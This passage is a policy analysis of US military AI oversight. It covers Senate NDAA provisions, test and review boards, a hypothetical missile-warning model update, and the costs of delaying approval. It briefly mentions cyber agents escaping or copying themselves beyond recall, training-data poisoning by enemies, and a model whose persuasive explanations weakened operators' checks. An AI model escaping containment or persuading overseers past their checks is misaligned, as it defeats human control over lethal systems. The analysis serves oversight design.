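The committee added material from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). Commanders would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Operators would need ways to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would keep records of how it selected targets. Those records would be very useful to investigators after a mistaken strike. But the requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", so a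 contractor could argue that a weapon acts too fast for supervision to be practicable.

Another provision would prohibit AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This ban would be stronger than the statement of policy in current law, but it wouldn't affect software that persuades a person to order a launch. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well, but the committee left out the targeting ban.

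Other sections deal with risks that Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover. By 15 December 2027, the Pentagon would have to write binding security standards for AI agents, including what they may do "at and beyond" its own networks and how to contain one that misbehaves. These standards are directly relevant to the risk of a cyber agent escaping. A senior official would also lead work on the threat of enemies deceiving American AI, for example by corrupting its training data. Neither section requires anyone to consider whether a rival would respond to the AI by preparing to strike first.

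### Who would do the testing?

Under the Coons-Reed bill, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to make sure that every covered system works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, including systems that the director's office doesn't normally oversee. But the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

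If only a tenth of the department's 378 or more AI projects needed the strictest testing, and each produced four new versions a year, the office would have to test about 150 versions a year, or roughly three a week. Limiting each project to one new version a year would reduce the total to about 38. An office with a third of its former budget might still be unable to test them all properly, so Congress would also have to fund the testing it requires.

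A draft from the House Armed Services Committee would authorise regional test centres and a shared list of test facilities. These would make it easier to find somewhere to test, but the military also needs enough independent people who know what to look for.

The Institute for Law & AI notes that the 2026 defence act already contains a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models. If the department assessed a commercial model once and shared the results, programmes would have less work to repeat, but each would still have to test how the model behaves in its own tool.

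### A record of failures

The committee's bill would also set up a repository of AI failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, counts it among the bill's significant measures. The repository could show the same flaw appearing in different systems, which separate reviews can't do. If a supply tool and a warning tool share a model, a strange mistake in a parts order may be the first sign of a problem in the warning tool.

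For incident reporting to work, every report would have to name the model and its version, and people who report their own near misses would need the same protection airline pilots get when they do so. Reviewers should receive the reports automatically and have the power to reopen an approval.

Most of the repository would have to be secret, but reviewers with security clearances could still use it. The department could publish the number of reports each year without describing any of them. A low number would not necessarily be good news, because it might mean people had stopped reporting.

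### Where the bill stands

Congress has not passed the defence bill, for reasons that have little to do with AI. The committee approved it by 18 votes to 9 in June. On 14 July, Democrats blocked it in the full Senate over the war against Iran, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). Senators voted 50 to 46 to start debate, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 to 212.

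Staff from the two armed services committees have since been working on a compromise. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the House as more favourable to industry and the Senate as sometimes more rigid, so the AI rules may change in the negotiations. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first step towards a vote on a large package that may include the defence bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that Thune said the text might appear over the weekend. Until it does, the public can't tell whether the AI provisions have survived.

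If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, the bills expire and the new Congress must start over. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that Democrats won both chambers in November and that Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. The AI rules would therefore have a good chance of returning, but probably not before late 2027.

### Reviewers who can refuse

Neither the bill nor the Federation of American Scientists' proposal creates a reviewer who is independent of the people promoting AI and can stop a system. The Navy's submarine safety programme already gives its reviewers this kind of independence and authority.

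For AI in the top tier, the Pentagon could set up a small board that reports to the deputy secretary. Its members might come from the testing office, the policy office and the National Nuclear Security Administration, but none could work for the programme under review or for the office responsible for spreading AI. The same rule should apply to the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. If that command ends up building the software that directs drones, it shouldn't also judge whether the software is safe. The Pentagon hopes to set up the command by next October, although Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about its support in Congress.

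A board like this might reject too many tools, because its members would be blamed for approving one that caused a disaster but not for rejecting a useful one. Letting the secretary of defense overrule the board in writing would reduce this problem. The secretary would then be responsible for the decision, and congressional committees could ask about it.

Finding qualified board members would be difficult. Most posts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division were empty in February 2026, and anyone who understands both advanced AI and nuclear operations could earn far more at a company. A board of perhaps eight people is feasible if it reviews only a few dozen systems and other offices run the tests. Such a board could not review every chatbot in the department, which is another reason to put few systems in the top tier.

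### A new version of the warning tool

Suppose the missile-warning tool has advised duty officers for a year. It shows them how likely an object on their screens is to be part of an attack, with a short written explanation. The supplier now delivers a new version of the model. The results in this example are invented.

Under the current public rules, the programme office would make most of the decisions. It would decide how much new testing the update needed, based mainly on the supplier's description and test results. Its engineers would run the standard tests, and an update that failed to meet the contract's requirements would not go ahead. They would then rate the remaining risk. If they counted the radar check and the duty crew as two independent safeguards, they could rate the risk as medium, and the programme manager could accept it. If they rated it higher, a more senior official would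 have to decide. For a large programme, the testing office would also have to approve the test plan. Classified nuclear rules may add checks, but the public rules don't require anyone outside the programme to compare the two versions.

A revised process could look like this:

| Step | Who decides | Evidence | What would stop the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the tier | Review board | A written path from a wrong answer to the worst outcome | Nothing, but a path to nuclear use means the strictest review |
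| Examine the change | Review board | The supplier's record of changes and a list of other tools that use the model | The supplier won't explain what it changed |
| Compare versions | Testing office | Both versions' answers to the same real, simulated and faked events | New errors that look like an attack |
| Test the crews | Testing office | Planted errors during long shifts | Crews catch fewer errors than before |
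| Consider the rival | Under secretary for policy | Red-team attacks and a wargame of the rival's response | A false alarm could set off military moves that a rival would see |
| Approve | Review board, then a named senior official | The full file, including dissenting views | Either of them refuses |
| Use | Strategic Command | Incident reports and regular retesting | The board withdraws approval, or it expires |

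The board puts the tool in the top tier because a false warning could contribute to a nuclear launch. For tools in this tier, any retraining of the model counts as a material change.

The supplier's record shows that the model now also writes intelligence summaries for the senior officers who would discuss a warning. Those officers could see a false alarm and a summary that supported it, without knowing that the same model produced both. A review of the warning tool alone would have missed this risk. The board won't allow the update until the summaries come from different software.

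Testers then give both versions 2,000 past events. The old version raises 40 false alarms and the new one 22, or 45 per cent fewer. Under the current process, that would probably be enough for approval. But the testers also compare the false alarms one by one. The new version avoids 30 of the old ones, repeats 10 and adds 12. All 12 involve rockets launched from ships in one part of the Pacific. The duty officers have spent a year learning when to doubt the old version, and they have no reason to expect these new errors. The testing office sends the model back to the supplier, which corrects it.

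In the next test, crews at the end of a night shift reject 57 of 60 planted false warnings with the old version but only 48 with the new one. The officers say the new version's explanations are more convincing. The programme removes the written explanation and leaves the probability and the raw sensor readings on the screen. When the testers repeat the trial with new examples, the crews reject 56, which is close enough to the old result for the update to continue.

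The policy office considers the update's effects outside the command centre. The new version of the tool warns 90 seconds earlier, and Strategic Command wants to use the time to start bomber engines sooner. A rival might detect this and raise its own alert level, as journalists feared after the false alarm of June 1980. The under secretary agrees to the update only if crews don't start their engines on the tool's warning alone, which leaves the extra 90 seconds for checking the alarm.

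The board approves the version for one year, or until the next change to the model, and a named official accepts the remaining risk in writing. Strategic Command keeps the old version ready in case it has to switch back.

All this could take months, and waiting is risky if the old version has a serious fault, so someone will eventually ask for a waiver. An urgent need can justify a waiver for a drone that the Army doesn't yet have. It is a much weaker argument for a new warning model, because the command already has one that its crews understand, and a crisis is a bad time to give them an unfamiliar one. If the old model fails, it is usually safer to turn it off and rely on the sensors directly, as long as the crews have practised doing so.

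The rules should still allow waivers, because people will ignore a rule that has no exceptions. They could require the secretary of defense to sign each waiver personally and name the step it skips. Each waiver would expire after 30 days, and the programme would have to complete the skipped step by then. A second waiver for the same tool would need a written opinion from the board.

Congress could discourage habitual waivers by requiring the Pentagon to publish how many waivers, approvals and refusals it issues. A rival would learn very little from a statement that the board had reviewed 30 systems and refused four, and that the secretary had waived a step for two. According to Field, the Senate's bill already restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives, and Congress could use the same restriction to enforce the publication of waiver figures.

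## When is delay the greater risk?

Soldiers go without a new defence while reviewers assess it, and some may die as a result. Officials seldom count those deaths in approval procedures. Pentagon leaders now want them to, and for some weapons that is reasonable.

### The case for speed

On 1 March 2026, a day after the war against Iran began, an Iranian drone hit an American command post at a Kuwaiti port and killed six soldiers. The week before, the unit had asked for more protection against drones, but it never arrived, according to International Business Times UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait*. In January 2024, a drone killed three soldiers at Tower 22 in Jordan. The Washington Post's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* reported that the base had no weapon able to shoot it down.

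These attacks show what is at stake, but they do not show that slow approval was to blame. The Army's report on the Kuwait attack, described in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), found that radar never detected the drone. A gun can't be aimed at a drone that nobody has detected.

Better evidence of slow approval comes from bases inside the United States. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) identifies more than 20 department documents on counter-drone systems, some of which contradict each other. Under a 2020 policy, officials had to buy a system and test it in an operational setting before they could apply for permission to use it. A large share of bases had no permission. This kind of delay only does harm,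 because contradictory policies don't help anyone find faults in a weapon.

Rivals also won't wait. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth let colonels and Navy captains buy and test drones themselves, as part of a push to outpace Russia and China. "Our major risk is risk-avoidance," he wrote, according to Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape*. If an enemy changes its drones every month, reviewers who take a year will approve a defence against drones the enemy no longer flies.

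Finally, weapons in use produce evidence that reviewers can't get any other way, because testers can't think of everything an enemy will try. Two officials behind Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's programme to speed up its adoption of autonomous systems, wrote in an October letter that "evidence will decide outcomes", meaning results from competitions, exercises and combat (described by MeriTalk).

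A laser on the Mexican border shows that field evidence can be useful but limited. It brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks, and the number of drones probing the border fell by three-quarters, according to military officials cited in CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. A laboratory test could not have shown that drop. But even if all 11 were the right targets, 11 shots are too few to rule out an error rate of almost one in four. In February the military had used a laser to shoot down a drone that belonged to the government's own border agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). That mistake closed some airspace but did not affect commercial flights.

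### The January strategy

In its AI strategy, issued on 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, made it a general rule to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy doesn't define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it.

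The department must therefore be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and this will be a main criterion when it chooses suppliers. A "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers", alongside contracting and hiring. Hegseth said in a speech that month that the department now treats such barriers as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

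Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Pentagon will measure success by how fast it adopts technology, not by whether the technology is reliable. This is mostly fair, since the strategy's measures for its leading projects are deployment speed and cycle time. But the strategy also calls for measures of "mission impact", which an unreliable tool might fail.

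A bigger problem is that the strategy applies one judgement about risk to every kind of AI. Its seven leading projects include chatbots for three million staff and AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Waiting may well be the greater risk for the chatbots, but the same may not be true for the agents. The strategy doesn't estimate the risk for either. Its public text never mentions nuclear weapons, although it has a classified annex.

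The 30-day target also conflicts with freezing a model to keep its test results valid. A command that spent three months reviewing each new version would miss the target every time.

### Recording the risk of inaction

Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026 is narrower and better designed. It covers counter-drone weapons whether or not they use AI. As Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports, officials must treat delay in handling a request as an operational risk. ExecutiveGov sets out the details:

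- Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.
- If an official hasn't answered within 30 days, the requester must tell the defense secretary's office.
- Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- A service can't repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.
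- Officials will issue interim approvals, which may carry conditions or a time limit, while the longer paperwork continues.

Interim approval depends on tests that support a judgement that the risk is "low or manageable", according to the Pentagon announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. It adds that the memo doesn't authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety, and doesn't change the rules for firing the weapons. The memo therefore still requires testing, though much depends on who decides which risks are manageable.

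The corrected copy of 5 November keeps this approach and tells officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The changes Vincent describes concern only lawyers. Completed legal reviews now go through the task force's legal adviser, and a deputy general counsel no longer helps coordinate a fielding review.

Requiring officials to write down the risks of delay is a good idea, because otherwise a cautious reviewer never has to defend a decision to do nothing. But officials apparently have to sign an explanation only when they refuse, which gives busy officials a reason to approve.

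### Friendly fire and allied bases

Caution can also protect military strength. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, made this argument in a letter to Hegseth on 12 June 2026, a week after NSPM-11 ordered a new Directive 3000.09. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to autonomous weapons killing American troops, allied soldiers or civilians in a host country (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). That country might then restrict American use of its bases or airspace. An enemy might therefore trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

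Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this threat and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also asked about targeting recommendations from decision-support software.

Friendly fire is common enough to worry about. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and on 4 December an American aircraft brought down an American F-16, whose pilot survived (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). Toropin doesn't attribute any of these losses to AI. The second half of Gallego's argument is more speculative, because the letter contains no example of an ally closing a base over an autonomous weapon. Losing a base this way is still a plausible harm, and a reviewer who counts only casualties would miss it.

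### Lin's six conditions

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, rejects the idea that AI is either good or bad for nuclear forces as a whole. He lists six conditions that each make a use less risky. The table applies these conditions, mostly by judgement, to software that predicts worn-out parts and to an advisory system that merges early-warning data and tells officers whether an attack is under way. It also scores a counter-drone gun, although Lin wrote the list for nuclear uses.

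| Condition | Parts predictor | Counter-drone gun | Early-warning adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Companies are developing something similar | Yes | Partly | No |
| People have time to check the output | Yes | Rarely | Barely |
| There is a clear right answer to compare it with | Yes | Usually | Only in peacetime |
| Everything else works without the AI | Yes | If crews can aim by hand | If designers keep it separate |
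| Something can limit the damage | Yes | Yes, a cut-off | Only before a launch |

Lin doesn't add the conditions up on a common scale, because he thinks they measure different things. He suggests that a use makes more sense the more conditions it meets. Counting conditions this way avoids false precision but can mislead, because an adviser that met every condition except the first could still help to start a nuclear war.

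Lin argues that an AI adviser would almost certainly have mistaken the simulation behind the November 1979 false alarm for a real attack, because a realistic simulation contains exactly the data that sensors would send during an attack. "Almost certainly" may be too strong, since an adviser with a direct link to each radar might have noticed that the radars had detected nothing. But Lin is right that someone has to be able to look beyond the data the AI receives.

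### What is a delay worth?

Delay is worth its cost when the expected loss it prevents exceeds the military benefit forgone. In symbols, that means:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > B × T

Here p₀ is the chance of an accident without the delay, p₁ is the chance with it, L is the size of the loss, B is the system's monthly benefit, and T is the delay in months. The numbers below are all invented and count only deaths.

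Suppose a counter-drone gun would save one soldier a month. Without testing, the gun would have a 40 per cent chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft and killing five people before anyone fixed the fault. A one-week trial with friendly aircraft flying nearby would cut that chance to 10 per cent, and six more months of review would cut it to 5 per cent.

Suppose that the present early-warning system has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a mistaken war that kills 10 million people, or 100 expected deaths a year. A sound early-warning adviser would halve the risk, so waiting six months for it would add 25 expected deaths. But there is a 5 per cent chance that the adviser has a hidden flaw, which would raise the chance of war to 1 in 1,000 a year and go unnoticed for two years. This possibility adds 0.05 × 0.002 × 10 million = 1,000 expected deaths. A six-month review would catch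 the flaw half the time.

| | Deaths prevented by waiting | Deaths caused by waiting | Wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun, one-week trial | 1.5 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Gun, six more months | 0.25 | 6 | No |
| Adviser, six months | 500 | 25 | Yes |

The gun should go into service after a week. Its benefit is large and immediate, its worst likely mistake is limited, and a short trial finds most of the faults. The counter-drone memo's interim approvals allow roughly this kind of early use. The adviser's benefit arrives slowly because an older system already does the job, while a single flaw could cause an enormous loss.

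Gallego's point can change the answer for the gun, because if a shootdown in an allied country also closed an important base, L would be larger than five deaths. The extra six months would be worth it once L exceeded the equivalent of 120 deaths. Quick approval could therefore be justified at a remote American base, while the same gun could need a longer review beside an ally's international airport.

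### Losses that nobody can undo

A soldier's death and a nuclear war are both irreversible, so irreversibility alone can't decide whether to delay. An army can survive a faulty gun, switch it off, find the fault and save more people later. Over many bases and many months, its losses will also come close to the average in the calculation. Losses from nuclear war can't be averaged out in this way. A government that delays the adviser for review can still field it next year, whereas it couldn't undo a nuclear war that began because it fielded the adviser without one.

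This is a reason to be more cautious than the calculation implies, but not to treat the loss as infinite. The present warning system could also start a war, so an infinite loss would rule out both keeping it and replacing it.

### Guessing the probabilities

The adviser's numbers are guesses. If the chance of a flaw and the chance that a flaw leads to war were both ten times lower, the review would prevent 5 deaths instead of 500 and still cause 25, so delay would be the greater risk.

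The result for the gun is much more robust. Even if the trial had definitely missed a fault and the longer review was certain to find it, another six months of review would save five lives, but six soldiers would die in that time for lack of the gun. The army would also learn fairly soon whether the gun saved one soldier a month.

The adviser can compare the two possible mistakes. Waiting needlessly would cause a net 20 expected deaths if the lower figures are right, while rushing would cause a net 475 if the higher ones are. An official who gave the higher figures even a 5 per cent chance of being right should therefore wait. Someone could reject those figures too, but would then need evidence that the flaw is very unlikely, which the review is meant to provide.

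### If a rival follows

The argument from competition assumes that rivals will field AI whatever the United States does. Lin gives it some support, because he too thinks nobody could verify an agreement to limit military AI. A government therefore can't count on a rival's restraint.

How much delay matters depends on what the system is for. Fielding a counter-drone gun late leaves soldiers exposed to drones that the enemy already has. But an American warning adviser does not correct a flaw in a Russian or Chinese one. If a rival has rushed out a bad adviser, a second bad adviser only adds another way for the same war to start. If American fielding prompts the rival to rush, expected deaths from hidden flaws rise from 1,000 to about 2,000.

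Lin points out that a country without missiles vulnerable to a first strike would face less danger from a false warning, though he takes no position on whether the United States should give up its own. Such a country would also have less need for a fast adviser.

Even for ordinary weapons, being first isn't always an advantage. In a debate described in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, participants noted that American strategy assumes a technological lead will automatically become a military advantage. But a drone gives its owner little advantage if crews don't trust it or an ally won't allow it on its territory.

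### What to approve quickly

Fast approval suits systems whose mistakes are limited, come to light quickly and can be stopped.

| System | Suitable approval |
|---|---|
| Software for maintenance, supplies or paperwork | Fast, with spot checks |
| Counter-drone guns and jammers at remote bases | Interim approval after a short trial |
| The same weapons near allied cities or civilian flights | Longer trial, with the host country informed |
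| Short-range autonomous attack drones | A few units first, with limits on area, time and number of strikes |
| Software that ranks targets | Limited use first, with independent checks of whom the strikes hit |
| Cyber agents that can copy themselves | Full review, because nobody may be able to recall them |
| Missile-warning advisers and tools that brief leaders on nuclear crises | Full review, and no interim approval |

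Targeting software is the hardest case. It may save soldiers' lives every day during a war, but one flaw could affect thousands of strikes, and the people best placed to report a mistake may have been killed by it. Releasing the software in stages keeps some of the benefit, but this only works if someone reviews the results before each expansion.

A record of the risk of inaction, like the counter-drone memo's, would be useful for every system in the table. Officials who approve a system should also have to sign a record of the risk of action, so that whoever reviews the decision can compare the two.
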